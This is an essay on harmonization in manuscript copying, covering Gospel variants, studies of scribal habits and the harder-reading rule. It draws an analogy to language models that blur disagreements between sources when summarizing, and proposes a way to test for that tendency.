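# Harmonization by copyists and language models, and how to test for faithful transmission

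## Copying, conflicting sources and what harmonization means

Harmonization is a term from textual criticism, the study of how texts change as people copy them and how to recover earlier wording. It means a change that makes a passage agree better with another source, the surrounding text, or what readers generally expect. Scholars know it best from the Gospels. Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories in slightly different words, and a copyist who knew one version could easily write it into another. Language models now copy, summarize and merge documents on a large scale, including documents that disagree. Experiments can show whether they remove such disagreements, as copyists sometimes did.

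The Lord's Prayer is a good example of the change because it appears in two Gospels. Matthew's version begins "Our Father in heaven". Luke's, as modern editors print it, begins with only "Father" and is shorter throughout. Most surviving manuscripts of Luke have a longer version, and the translators' notes in Biblia's *Luke 11:2–4* list which manuscripts add which phrases. Every added phrase in the table below also appears in Matthew. The first three rows follow the transcriptions and variant list in *Luke 11:2*, an online collection of manuscript texts, and the last row follows the translators' notes.

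| Phrase in Luke's prayer | Vaticanus (4th c.) | Sinaiticus, first hand (4th c.) | Codex L | Alexandrinus (5th c.) | Bezae (5th c.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "our" (Father) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "in heaven" (after "Father") | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| "your will be done ..." | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "deliver us from the evil one" | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A place-by-place table of this kind is called a collation. In this one, L has "our" without "in heaven", and Sinaiticus has the petition about God's will without either, which suggests that the phrases entered Luke separately. An early corrector of Sinaiticus added the last line, and a later one removed it. In Bezae, Jesus also tells the disciples, just before the prayer, not to babble like the rest, a warning that belongs to Matthew 6:7.

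The table alone does not prove that the prayer grew, because copyists could have shortened a longer version. Willker (2009), in *A Textual Commentary on the Greek Gospels*, finds no reason why anyone would have dropped the closing petition and calls the additions clear harmonizations. Samuel Tregelles, a nineteenth-century editor excerpted in *Luke 11:2*, cites testimony from outside the manuscripts, naming the third-century theologian Origen as an express witness that Luke lacked the last two phrases in the table.

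Suppose a fire officer reports that a warehouse burned on 14 March, and an insurance assessor dates the same fire to 12 March. Someone gives both reports to a language model and asks for a summary, which begins, "The fire broke out on 12 March." A reader who has only the summary would see no sign that the officer gave another date, just as a reader who owned only Alexandrinus would have found nothing odd in Luke's prayer.

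### Copies without an original

Before printing, people copied books by hand, reading a stretch of an older copy and then writing it out. Textual critics call the older copy the exemplar. Each surviving copy is a witness, and its wording at a given place is its reading. Readings that differ between witnesses are called variants.

*The Gospel of Matthew in a Sixth-Century Manuscript Family* (Hixson, 2017) explains that no original manuscript of the New Testament survives, so editors work from copies and copies of copies. The exemplar, the text a copyist worked from, has usually disappeared too. Without it, nobody can know for certain which changes the copyist made. The copyist of Alexandrinus may have expanded Luke's prayer himself, or he may have accurately copied an exemplar that someone else had already expanded.

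Editors therefore compare witnesses and infer the earlier wording. *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020) describes the result as a hypothesis about how the text stood at some point in time, which can come closer to the original than any surviving copy. Editors rely heavily on two tools. One is a preference for the harder reading, meaning the variant a copyist would more likely have found odd and wished to change. The other is the stemma, a family tree showing which witnesses descend from which.

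Around 384, Jerome told Pope Damasus in *Jerome's Preface to the Gospels* that bad translators, confident but unskilled revisers and sleepy scribes had introduced errors into the Latin copies of the Gospels. He also described harmonization, in which people revised the other Gospels to match whichever one they had read first, so that "in Mark are many things of Luke, and even of Matthew".

### How a language model copies

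A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of writing. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the source document and y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ are the tokens of the output, then

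P(y₁ ... yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | x, y₁ ... yₙ₋₁).

The source is part of the text so far, so it affects every factor in the product, as does everything the model learned in training. Generating text this way involves no separate mode for verbatim copying, so the model reproduces "14 March" only if it gives those tokens a high enough probability at that point. A model's learned expectation is what it would tend to write from its training alone, without the source.

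Pardee (2016), in *Scribal Harmonization in Greek Manuscripts of the Synoptic Gospels*, distinguishes the physical exemplar on the desk from a "cognitive exemplar", the version of a saying that the copyist remembered from years of hearing, reading and copying. When the two differed, the copyist sometimes wrote the remembered version, usually without deciding to. The resemblance to language models is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of how often a model does the same.

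Three kinds of system matter here. A summarizer is a model, or a program built around one, that turns documents into a shorter text. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results. A pipeline is a sequence of such steps in which each output becomes the next input. Editors' terms apply to these systems with little change. A model output that reports an earlier text is a witness to that text, and the text the model worked from is the output's exemplar. The summary of the fire has two exemplars, and readers can open both to check it, which editors of ancient texts can rarely do.

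### What a change can move toward

Pardee reserves the word harmonization for the influence of parallel material from another Gospel or gospel tradition. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, uses wider categories that cover harmonization to parallel passages, to the immediate context and to general usage. These categories suit language models better, because a model has learned patterns about almost any subject, whether or not it is given a second document.

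Luke's prayer illustrates the influence of another source, and the angel's greeting to Mary in Luke 1:28 illustrates the influence of the surrounding text. Many manuscripts add "blessed are you among women" to the greeting. Elizabeth says this to Mary fourteen verses later, and Willker thinks copyists probably took it from there. One manuscript, 1071, also includes Elizabeth's next words, about the fruit of Mary's womb. General expectation affects copying through stock phrases. One of Wilson's examples is "scribes and Pharisees", a pair so familiar that a copyist who met one half might supply the other.

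The officer's date could change to 12 March in each of these ways. The model might take that date from the assessor. It might infer it from the officer's own report, if a later page says investigators arrived on 13 March, "the day after the fire". Or it might write 12 March because it learned in training about a famous fire on that date.

The targets of harmonization often overlap. Willker traces the additions in Luke 11:2 to Matthew "and/or" common liturgical usage. The wording doesn't show which, because a copyist who prayed in Matthew's words every day could have added them from memory. In Luke 11:13, where Luke promises the "holy spirit", the papyrus P45 has a "good spirit" and Bezae a "good gift". "Good" could come from "good gifts" earlier in the verse or from "good things" in Matthew's parallel, and Willker leans toward the immediate context. The source is easier to identify with a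 language model, because an experimenter can remove one possible source and see whether the change still occurs.

A change away from one target may also be a change toward another. In Luke's version of the Lord's Prayer, the medieval manuscript 700 has a request for God's holy spirit to come and cleanse those who pray, instead of "your kingdom come", and manuscript 162 has nearly the same. The biblical scholar B. H. Streeter argued that Luke probably wrote this, because copyists were under such pressure to make the two prayers alike that the version least like Matthew's deserved trust. Willker thinks that someone probably adapted a different liturgical prayer, though he leaves the verdict open. If he is right, the copyist departed from Matthew but still followed a familiar text. An experimenter has to name the target before counting changes, or almost any change will look like a move toward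 some target.

### Changes that are easily confused with harmonization

Many copying errors have nothing to do with making sources agree. Manuscripts 174 and 788 lack the question about the fish in Luke 11:11, perhaps because the copyist's eye jumped from one phrase to an identical one further on. Such an omission can create agreement by accident if the lost words were the ones that conflicted with another source. A summarizer omits most of its source by design, so a missing detail is weak evidence of anything. Other errors are random. At Luke 11:15, P45 has a strange word for "strong" or "bold" people, and one suggestion is that somebody misheard the Greek for "crowds".

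Conflation joins two rival readings into a new one that contains both. In Luke 10:42 Jesus tells Martha that one thing is needed. A few witnesses have "few things" there, and others have "few things, or only one". Bruce Metzger, a leading twentieth-century textual critic, thought the longest reading was a conflation of the other two. Willker disagrees because so few witnesses have "few things" by itself, and he prefers the long reading as the original. If one source dated a fire to 12 March and another to 14 March, a model that wrote "the fire broke out on 12 March and flared up again on 14 March" would be conflating them and inventing an event that appears in neither source.

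A writer can also leave the disagreement unresolved and report that the officer gives 14 March and the assessor 12 March. In antiquity, the tables of Eusebius, bishop of Caesarea, which Jerome included in his edition of the Gospels, served a similar purpose. Readers could use the tables and the numbers beside each passage to find its parallels in the other Gospels and compare the accounts without anybody altering them.

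The invented summary, "The fire broke out on 12 March", is hard to classify because it doesn't attribute the date to either source. The model may have changed the fire officer's date to match the assessor's, or it may have chosen the assessor's date and left out the officer's. The reader doesn't learn of the disagreement in either case, but only the first is harmonization in the strict sense. Had the model written "the fire officer dates the fire to 12 March", that would be harmonization on any definition, because it changes the officer's reading to match the assessor's.

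### A working definition

Because so many processes can produce the same sentence, the useful question concerns a tendency across many changes. **A tendency to harmonize exists when departures from the source move toward one of these targets more often than the reverse change occurs.**

A change is harmonizing when the source has reading *a*, the target has reading *b*, and the copy replaces *a* with *b*. The reverse occurs when the source and target both have *b* but the copy has *a*. In the fire case, measuring the reverse means running a second version in which both reports have 12 March and counting the summaries that attribute 14 March to the officer. "More often" then means more often per opportunity, for the same pair of readings.

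A looser count, which treats any departure from agreement as the reverse change, is badly misleading. If a model gets 3 percent of dates wrong and picks each wrong date at random from thirty possibilities, it will produce the assessor's date by chance once in a thousand attempts where the sources disagree, but will break the agreement thirty times in a thousand where they agree. The loose count would make this model look strongly biased against harmonizing, even though it has no bias in either direction.

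The same problem occurs in real manuscripts. In a study of 4,200 singular readings (those found in only one witness, and so probably the work of its copyist), Wilson counted 136 changes toward a parallel passage and 301 away from one, even after setting aside 110 that a mechanical slip could explain. Wilson points out that there are far more ways to produce discord than harmony, and most of the discord came from dropped words, so he does not conclude that copyists disliked agreement. If the harmonizing change always adds words and the reverse always removes them, a habit of omission will distort the comparison. A fair test therefore uses readings of similar length, or includes both harmonizing changes that add words and harmonizing changes that remove them.

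Under this definition, one smooth output also cannot prove harmonization. Without the source, nobody can tell whether the copyist changed anything. Even with the source, a single change toward the target is weak evidence, because a copyist with no tendency would make half of their changes in that direction if both directions were equally likely. Suppose instead that a researcher gives a model equal numbers of both arrangements, drawn from many different documents, and finds twenty changes between the paired readings. If the model had no tendency, eighteen or more would go toward the target in only about one in 5,000 such experiments.

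## What surviving manuscripts show about harmonizing copyists

Counting changes this way requires the source, which scholars of ancient manuscripts rarely have. They therefore start with singular readings to work out what a copyist changed.

### How scholars infer a copyist's habits

Fenton Hort, who co-edited an influential Greek New Testament in 1881, judged the copyist of Vaticanus by these readings. In the history of the method that Hixson gives, Hort describes a patient and rather mechanical worker who harmonized chiefly between neighbouring clauses or verses and only occasionally between parallel passages. Ernest Colwell made the approach systematic in the 1960s, and James Royse later refined it. It works as follows:

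1. Compare the manuscript with published records of other witnesses and list every reading that no other known manuscript has.
2. Assume that the copyist created these readings.
3. Set aside nonsense words and mere spelling differences, which reveal little about changes of meaning.
4. Sort the rest into additions, omissions, substitutions and changes of word order, and note which of them also bring the text closer to a parallel passage or to the context.

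Colwell applied an early form of this method to three papyri. He found that the copyist of P75 was careful, the copyist of P66 was careless, and the copyist of P45 reproduced the thought more than the exact words, harmonizing and smoothing the text. In *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, Royse (2010) extended the study to the six most extensive early manuscripts of the New Testament.

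In all six, the copyists omitted words more often than they added them. Head (2004), in *The Habits of New Testament Copyists*, found the same in small fragments of John's Gospel, where harmonization to the context was also fairly common. In Wilson's larger sample, omissions outnumber additions by 1,712 to 1,088. Harmonizations to other books are much rarer among singular readings. P45 has eight that agree with a parallel in another Gospel. P72, a copy of Jude and the letters of Peter, has seven that agree with more distant books such as Colossians and Hebrews.

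### What singular readings miss

A singular reading may be older than the manuscript that contains it. At Mark 16:14, Codex Washingtonianus has an exchange between the disciples and the risen Jesus that no other surviving manuscript of Mark includes. Jerome had seen part of it in other copies, so the copyist of Washingtonianus almost certainly inherited it, but the method would count it as the copyist's own change. The method also misses any change that two copyists made independently, because a reading found in two manuscripts is not singular. Colwell expected these two kinds of error to balance out.

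Hixson tested that assumption on three luxury Gospel books, numbered 022, 023 and 042, which sixth-century copyists wrote in silver and gold ink on purple parchment. All three copyists worked from the same lost exemplar. Where two of the books agree against the third, their shared reading is normally the exemplar's. Where only two survive and they differ, Hixson judges each case individually and grades his confidence. After reconstructing the exemplar's text of Matthew, he applied the singular-readings method to each book as if the other two had been lost, and compared the results with the copyists' actual changes.

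The method did badly. Of 65 meaningful readings that looked unique, 46 were already in the exemplar. Of 81 meaningful changes the copyists made, 61 also occur in other manuscripts, so the method missed them. It found 39 apparent harmonizations and the copyists made 37, but only 13 readings are in both groups. It did worst on additions. Across the three books, the copyists added words seven times and omitted them nine times, but the method found 19 additions and 4 omissions, which would suggest that they liked to expand the text.

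Royse answers the problem of inherited readings by allowing that singular readings may describe a "complex scribe", meaning everyone who copied the text after it branched off from the rest of the tradition. The readings would then show how that line of copyists behaved, even if nobody could tell the individuals apart. Hixson replies that the method still leaves out the many changes that other copyists also made.

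Those losses vary. Dirk Jongkind studied a stretch of 1 Chronicles in Codex Sinaiticus where corrections probably reveal where the copyist had departed from the exemplar. He estimated that copyists of unrelated manuscripts had also made between 5 and 14 percent of those changes. Presumably few people knew 1 Chronicles by heart, whereas Hixson's copyists were working on Matthew in the sixth century, when a standard wording was already familiar. Copyists who remember the same version will tend to make the same change, so singular readings are an especially poor guide to harmonization.

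Occasionally both a copy and its exemplar survive. Codex Mediolanensis, a sixth-century Latin manuscript, contains a tenth-century copy of its own text of John 13:1–18:36. David Parker compared the two and found that the later copyist usually followed a corrector or repaired a mistake, and tended to bring the wording into line with the majority of manuscripts. This kind of change doesn't require a parallel passage, because the copyist, or the corrector before him, was moving the text toward the version most readers knew.

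### Harmonization in the early Gospels

Pardee set out to catalogue every harmonizing variant in 44 incomplete Greek manuscripts of Matthew, Mark and Luke from the second to the fifth century, and in Codex Vaticanus. He used singular readings to profile individual copyists, and readings that several manuscripts share to describe harmonization in general. Including shared readings recovers much of the evidence that Colwell's method discards, but it requires more judgement, because a shared reading might be older than all the manuscripts that have it.

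In 2019 Pardee published a book version, *Scribal harmonization in the synoptic gospels*, which ends with the fourth century and adds Codex Sinaiticus. According to a review by Foster (2019), Pardee analysed 94 variants in P45 and judged that parallels in other Gospels had likely influenced 31 of them and very likely another 15. Some earlier scholars had thought P45 contained few harmonizations. The gap between these 46 readings and the eight singular ones shows how much the total depends on which readings a scholar counts.

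Copyists changed Mark and Luke to agree with Matthew more often than they changed Matthew to agree with either of them. Matthew is the only possible source for 41 percent of the harmonizing variants in the book, and a possible source for up to 62 percent. Luke is the clear source for 15.7 percent and Mark for 12.1 percent, so Matthew accounts for about 60 percent of the variants with a single clear source. It would account for a third if copyists had borrowed equally from all three Gospels and the manuscripts contained equal amounts of each. The manuscripts don't contain equal amounts, and a copyist of Matthew could borrow only from Mark and Luke, so these percentages measure the preference only roughly. Still, the preference fits the idea that copyists tended to change the text to match the version they knew best, since Matthew was the most widely used Gospel in the early church.

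Familiarity doesn't explain every case, because Matthew, the best-known Gospel, also picked up wording from less popular ones. The copyist of 042 often changed Matthew to agree with Mark, and the exemplar of the three purple books already had a number of readings in Matthew that agreed with Luke.

*Copyists' Harmonizations of the Synoptic Gospels* (Zarley, 2022) quotes a review by the New Testament scholar Larry Hurtado, who reports that the harmonizations Pardee identified are mainly one-word differences and are generally infrequent in the earliest centuries. They include substitutions, additions, omissions and changes of word order. Omissions are easy to overlook. At Matthew 9:36, for example, Jesus pities the crowds because they are harassed and thrown down, like sheep without a shepherd. The copyist of manuscript 022 left out "harassed and thrown down", which made the sentence match Mark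 6:34.

Some changes are larger. In Vaticanus and Sinaiticus, Matthew 27:49 includes someone stabbing Jesus with a spear, an event otherwise found only in John's Gospel. Streeter's *Interpolation and Assimilation* (1924) explains the sentence as an attempt to harmonize the two Gospels. He also suggests that some manuscripts lack the words saying Jesus was taken up into heaven at Luke 24:51 because a copyist wanted Luke to agree with Acts, which places the ascension forty days later. In his view, harmonization was the main cause of corruption in the Gospels and affected every line of transmission, though it affected Vaticanus less than most. This is compatible with Hurtado's "infrequent", because a few small changes in each copy can accumulate over many generations of copying.

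Scholars can count only the manuscripts that happened to survive. Many of the early ones are scraps. P101, for instance, preserves parts of only eight verses of Matthew. A fragment that small may contain no passage where the Gospels differ in an interesting way. Nearly all the early papyri come from Egypt, where the dry climate preserved them, and copyists elsewhere may have behaved differently. Foster also questions Pardee's decision to stop where the text supposedly became more stable, and regrets the lack of a comparison with Codex Bezae, a fifth-century manuscript with many apparent harmonizations.

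### Why Pardee calls most harmonization reflexive

Pardee calls most of these changes "reflexive", meaning that copyists drew on the version they remembered, their cognitive exemplar, without deciding to change the text. The alternative is that copyists knew the Gospels differed and tried to reconcile them.

Pardee's main evidence against a deliberate programme is that the changes are small and irregular. An editor who wanted Luke to agree with Matthew would have found disagreements to fix in almost every shared story, but copyists changed one word and then left the next disagreement alone. Hixson reached a similar conclusion about the purple Gospels, where none of the 128 changes he identified seems to have a theological motive. Douglas Burleson compared five groups of closely related manuscripts and found accidental omissions and harmonization to both context and parallels, but no widespread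 rewriting for doctrinal reasons.

The way people copied allowed their memory to interfere. Colwell thought the copyist of P75 sometimes worked letter by letter and the copyist of P66 by syllables. Later scholars argued that copyists usually took in a meaningful stretch of text and held it in mind while writing. Hixson's data support this later view. In 042 he found 33 places where the copyist added or dropped text, including slips the copyist later corrected, and only four of them involved a syllable. If copyists had usually worked syllable by syllable, more of their slips should have been that size.

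Individual changes sometimes show whether a copyist harmonized on purpose. At Matthew 26:59, the copyist of 042 began to write a word in the form it has in Mark 14:55, then altered its ending to fit Matthew's grammar, and later restored Matthew's reading. This sequence seems unplanned. At Matthew 12:28, Jesus casts out demons "by the Spirit of God", but the copyist of 022 wrote "by the finger of God", as in Luke 11:20. This copyist left gaps for some sacred words while writing the rest in silver, then filled the gaps in gold. The gap here suited the short abbreviation for "Spirit", and the copyist squeezed the longer word "finger" into it. Hixson concludes that the change was intentional, because the cramped space would have reminded the copyist of the exemplar's wording.

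Evidence this good is rare. For most readings, scholars infer whether a change was deliberate from its size and from whether the copyist made similar changes elsewhere. An editor who intervened only occasionally would leave much the same traces as a copyist with a strong memory, so "reflexive" reasonably describes the overall pattern, but it is uncertain whether any particular change was reflexive.

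### Systematic editing in Hebrew manuscripts

The Samaritan Pentateuch, the Samaritan community's version of the first five books of the Bible, contains deliberate harmonization. At Exodus 14:12 the Israelites, trapped beside the sea, remind Moses that they had asked him in Egypt to leave them alone. The standard Hebrew text includes no such request in its account of their time in Egypt, but the Samaritan version adds one after Exodus 6:9.

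The editors filled other gaps the same way. In the plague stories, the standard text often gives God's message to Pharaoh and leaves readers to assume that Moses delivered it. The Samaritan version adds the delivery, repeating the message almost word for word. In Exodus 18, where Moses appoints judges, it inserts Moses's own account of the event from Deuteronomy 1. These additions are too long to be slips of memory, so the editors must have noticed that something was missing and found or composed words to fill the gap.

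Some of the Dead Sea Scrolls, including the Exodus scroll 4QpaleoExod-m, have many of the same expansions but apparently lack the Samaritans' additional commandment about worship on Mount Gerizim. The textual critic Emanuel Tov calls such manuscripts "pre-Samaritan". The expansions were therefore already circulating when the Samaritans adopted this form of the text, so sectarian belief does not explain them. The editors seem to have wanted a complete and consistent story.

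Even so, these copyists left many disagreements in place. In the Ten Commandments, the standard text of Exodus tells people to "remember" the Sabbath, while Deuteronomy tells them to "keep" it. The Samaritan Exodus also has "keep", but it still explains the Sabbath by the creation of the world, while Deuteronomy still explains it by the escape from Egypt. A text can therefore contain whole inserted passages and remain inconsistent elsewhere. This means inconsistency alone can't prove that a change was accidental, and the length of the change is better evidence.

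### Joining two readings at Luke 24:53

A copyist who knew two versions could also keep both. Luke's Gospel ends with the disciples in the temple, "blessing God" in P75, Vaticanus and Sinaiticus, and "praising God" in Bezae. Alexandrinus and most later manuscripts have "praising and blessing God". Hort regarded this longer reading as a conflation of the other two and used it, with several similar cases, to argue that the form of the text found in most medieval manuscripts was late.

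Conflation explains the long reading more simply than the alternative, that the long reading came first and copyists shortened it. Both Greek verbs end in *-ountes*, so a copyist's eye could have jumped from the end of "praising" to the end of "blessing". That would leave "praising" alone, as in Bezae. But P75 and Vaticanus have "blessing" alone, which would require a second accident or a deliberate cut. Even if the long reading is a conflation, somebody must have replaced one verb with the other at an earlier stage.

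Unlike a harmonization, the joined reading keeps all the words of both versions, but it hides the disagreement between them. A reader of Alexandrinus would think that Luke had written both verbs.

### Greek and Latin classics

Evidence from other ancient literature suggests that copyists of the Bible shared their basic habits with other copyists, although they worked with sacred books that they heard and recited constantly. *Interpolation and Assimilation* summarizes the work of Albert Clark, an Oxford Latinist who studied the manuscripts of Greek and Latin classics and concluded that copyists were far more likely to omit text by accident than to insert it. He compared a text to a traveller who loses some luggage at every change of trains. Streeter accepted the finding but thought the Gospels were a partial exception, because readers knew other traditions about Jesus and could write them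 in the margin, and a later copyist might then move them into the text.

Copyists also introduced familiar wording into the classics. The classicist Martin West, whom Hixson quotes, observed that memories of well-known authors such as Homer and Virgil could enter a text even when the copyist had not recently been copying them. Early papyri of Homer contain many lines that the standard text lacks, and a good number of these come from similar scenes elsewhere in the poems. Homer's epics, like the Gospels, describe similar events in similar words, so copyists had many chances to carry wording from one passage into another.

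*Scribal Errors in Ancient Greek and Latin Manuscript Traditions* (Rossini, 2021) collects mistakes that editors normally discard and groups them by how the wrong word relates to the right one. A copyist might write a synonym, a more general or more specific term, or a word suggested by the surrounding text. Such slips make sense only if the copyist was processing the passage's meaning as well as the shapes of its letters. Rossini chose examples whose causes seemed possible to identify, so her collection shows which kinds of slip occurred but not how often.

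### Rates for comparison with language models

The most useful rates come from the three purple Gospels Hixson studied, because their copyists shared an exemplar that he could reconstruct. The table counts meaningful changes, excluding spelling and nonsense, in the parts of Matthew that survive in at least two of the books. Hixson adjusted the rates so that ten leaves represent the same amount of text in each book.

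| Copyist | Meaningful changes per 10 leaves | Harmonizations per 10 leaves | Harmonizations among meaningful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 4.69 | 1.02 | 5 of 23 |
| 023 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 3 of 6 |
| 042 | 7.11 | 3.96 | 29 of 52 |

The copyist of 042 harmonized almost six times as often as the copyist of 023, although both copied the same book from the same exemplar. The counts for 023 are so small that one more or one fewer harmonization would noticeably change its rate. Even 042 has only one harmonization in about every 160 of its short lines. An experimenter should therefore expect models to differ from one another, and should use enough text to detect a rare event.

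A model that copied as these copyists did would mostly change single words, usually toward the better-known version. Different models would often make the same change independently, as the copyists of Matthew did. A model that inserted whole sentences to remove a contradiction would be more like the editors behind the Samaritan Pentateuch, and the experimenter would want to check whether it had been instructed to produce a consistent account.

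Over half of the changes in 042 are harmonizations, but Hixson's table doesn't count how often the copyist introduced a disagreement where Matthew and its parallel had matched. The 29 harmonizations therefore show that the copyist often moved Matthew toward other texts, but not how much more often than away from them.

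## Why editors prefer the harder reading, and how well the rule holds

When two manuscripts differ and their exemplars are lost, an editor has to work out which reading produced the other. Mark 1:2 is a standard example. Sinaiticus, Vaticanus and Bezae introduce a quotation with "in Isaiah the prophet", while Alexandrinus and most medieval manuscripts have "in the prophets". The quotation begins with words from Malachi and then moves to Isaiah, so the first reading looks like a mistake. Most modern editors print it anyway. They reason that a copyist who noticed the problem could easily have fixed it by writing "the prophets", but would have had little reason to make accurate wording inaccurate.

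### From Erasmus to Griesbach

The Talmud scholar Rabbeinu Tam made this argument in the twelfth century. He defended a wording as the Talmud author's own because students who correct a text don't do so to make it difficult. Erasmus, who published a Greek New Testament in 1516, often reasoned the same way. At Luke 2:33, where some manuscripts had "his father" and others had "Joseph", he suspected that someone had changed "his father" for fear of calling Joseph the father of Jesus. At Mark 8:31, he preferred "after three days" to "on the third day" because the first seems to contradict the resurrection story. He also thought "in the prophets" at Mark 1:2 was the altered reading.

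Krans (2006) points out in *Beyond What Is Written* that Erasmus asked which of two readings could have given rise to the other, and tried to imagine what had bothered the copyist, rather than simply picking the more difficult reading. Krans thinks "the principle of the easier reading" would be a better name for this method, since Erasmus mostly explained how the easier reading arose.

Erasmus came closest to stating a general rule in a 1519 note on 1 Corinthians 15:51. He wrote that a careless or poorly educated reader, offended by an apparent absurdity, had probably changed the text. But he called the absurd-looking reading *suspectior*, which normally means "more suspect", the opposite of what his argument requires. Jean Le Clerc, who later edited his works, proposed replacing the word with one meaning "truer". Bentley (1978), in *Erasmus, Jean Le Clerc, and the Principle of the Harder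 Reading*, defends the printed word, arguing that it can mean "more esteemed". Krans suspects that a "not" was accidentally dropped from the sentence. If he is right, an editor who preferred the harder reading here would be preserving a mistake.

Le Clerc published his own version of the rule in 1697, in a passage that Bentley quotes. He held that when the manuscripts are equally old and equally good, and every reading suits the subject, the context and the author's style, the most obscure reading is probably the true one and the others are explanations of it. He also warned that if a reading occurs in only one manuscript and removes a difficulty found in all the others, a copyist or critic may have invented it.

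In 1725 Johann Albrecht Bengel, a Lutheran schoolmaster who was preparing an edition of the Greek New Testament, reduced the rule to four Latin words. Bible Research's *Rules* translates them as "before the easy reading, stands the difficult". Bengel also considered other evidence, and his later list of criteria includes the age, number and diversity of the witnesses.

Johann Jakob Griesbach, whose second edition of the Greek New Testament appeared in 1796, defined more specifically what makes a reading difficult. He preferred obscure readings to plain ones, harsh style to smooth style, and rare words to common ones. He also preferred a reading that seems false at first but proves true on examination. "In Isaiah the prophet" arguably qualifies, because an author might name only the better-known of two prophets. Griesbach rejected readings that arose when a copyist's eye wandered to a neighbouring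 word or ending, however odd the result.

His first rule was to prefer the shorter reading, because "scribes were much more prone to add than to omit". It had many exceptions. Griesbach kept the longer reading if:

- two similar endings could have made a copyist skip the words between them;
- the missing words might have seemed obscure, offensive or contrary to a parallel passage;
- the missing words were small ones that a copyist could drop without damaging the sense;
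- the shorter reading made no sense at all.

In the discussion under Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Brevior lectio* (2005), textual critics trace the basic rule to Johann Jakob Wettstein, an editor before Griesbach, and note that Griesbach offered no evidence for it. One participant suggests that early scholars saw that old manuscripts were shorter than the usual printed text and concluded that later copyists had added words. He admits that this is speculation, but it would explain why scholars believed that copyists tended to add words when nobody had measured whether they did.

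### The rule as a ratio

The reasoning behind the rule compares two probabilities. Let H be the harder reading and E the easier one. Then

odds that H is original = [P(author wrote H) / P(author wrote E)] × [P(H becomes E) / P(E becomes H)].

The first fraction is the prior odds, which compare how likely the author was to have written each reading, before the editor considers what copyists do. If both were equally likely, this fraction is 1, and only the copying rates matter.

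Suppose copyists change a harder reading (H) to an easier one (E) 2 percent of the time and make the reverse change 0.5 percent of the time. The odds that H is original are 0.02 / 0.005, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. If accidents raise the rate of the reverse change to 2 percent, the odds become even, although copyists still remove difficulties just as often. An editor therefore needs to know how often copyists create difficulties by accident as well as how often they remove them.

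At Mark 1:2, harmonization could have produced the harder reading. Matthew and Luke both name Isaiah when they quote the same prophecy about a voice in the wilderness, so a copyist who remembered either Gospel might have written "Isaiah" in Mark too. Copyists did supply the name wrongly at Matthew 13:35, where the first hand of Sinaiticus and several other manuscripts attribute a line from a psalm to Isaiah. These possibilities weaken the argument from difficulty, but the early manuscripts also favour "Isaiah". Wallace's *Textual Criticism* lists Mark 1:2–3 among the passages that copyists changed intentionally.

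Erasmus probably chose the wrong reading at Luke 6:26 because he preferred the harder one. Jesus warns people whom everyone praises that their ancestors treated the false prophets the same way. Some copies have just "prophets", which is harder to understand. Bentley thinks a copyist more likely wrote this by mistake, repeating the pattern of a similar sentence three verses earlier, which made the wording fit its context but the sense worse.

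### Wilson's count of harder and easier readings

Wilson tested the rule as part of his 2011 study of singular readings. He chose 11 of the study's 33 chapters and catalogued every kind of singular reading in them, including substitutions and changes of word order, for a total of 2,279. He classified each one by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the reading impossible as vocabulary, as grammar or in its context? If so, it is nonsense.
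2. Does it change the meaning? If so, does the text make more or less logical sense as a result?
3. Does it change only the style? If so, is the text harsher or smoother?

Any remaining readings counted as neutral. Wilson also classified 750 readings found in only two or three manuscripts, and recorded which of the singular readings someone later corrected.

| Effect of the reading | Found in one manuscript | Found in two or three | Singular readings later corrected |
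|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 558 | 55 | 145 |
| Harder sense | 244 | 64 | 42 |
| Harsher style | 606 | 231 | 100 |
| Neutral | 675 | 301 | 41 |
| Smoother style | 188 | 95 | 18 |
| Easier sense | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 2,279 | 750 | 346 |

Eight singular readings made the sense easier, while 244 made it harder. Harsher readings outnumbered smoother ones by about 3 to 1. Wilson concludes that singular readings offer very little evidence for the harder-reading rule. He also checked four earlier studies of copyists, including Royse's, and found that between 0 and 1.2 percent of the readings improved the sense. He had to rely partly on which readings those scholars chose to discuss, and he acknowledges that he may have missed some improvements.

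Wilson has since written a book on the same subject. Evangelical Textual Criticism's *New book* (2026) describes the book as an analysis of more than ten thousand readings. The figures here come from the earlier study.

The classification depends on what counts as difficult. Wilson argues that his procedure is rigorous because it gives consistent results across chapters, but one scholar could also get consistent results from a debatable standard. He used logic to judge whether a reading made sense, whereas a copyist might have objected to a logical statement because it seemed irreverent. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model, avoids some of this subjectivity, but it doesn't measure whether a copyist would have taken offence.

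### How omissions make a text harsher

Much of the imbalance in style arises because copyists often dropped small words, and Greek sentences usually still make sense without them. In Matthew 20, for example, manuscript 1346 lacks the verb "said" at verse 13, manuscript 69 lacks "my" at verse 23, and manuscript 565 lacks the name "Jesus" at verse 30. The reader can supply each missing word from context, but the sentence is more abrupt. Wilson therefore considers the harsher style almost inevitable when copyists omit more than they add.

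Dropping a word in this way makes the text both shorter and harsher than the original. An editor may count these as two separate reasons to prefer the altered text, even though both result from the same accident.

Defenders of the shorter-reading rule can answer that Griesbach made an exception for small words. Jongkind similarly noted that most of the omissions in Royse's study fall under Griesbach's exceptions. Wilson replies that 81 percent of the omissions in his own study are one or two words long, so the supposed exception covers most cases. Griesbach's exceptions would often lead an editor to the right answer, but they contradict his general claim that copyists were more likely to add words than omit them.

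Longer omissions don't support that claim either. Wilson found that 124 of the 323 omissions of three words or more had no matching beginnings or endings that could have made the copyist's eye jump. An editor who sees no mechanical cause for an omission therefore can't assume that the longer reading is an addition.

### Why the counts don't settle the question

Wilson counted changes without adjusting for how many opportunities copyists had to make them. A copyist can create a difficulty almost anywhere but can remove one only where the text already has one.

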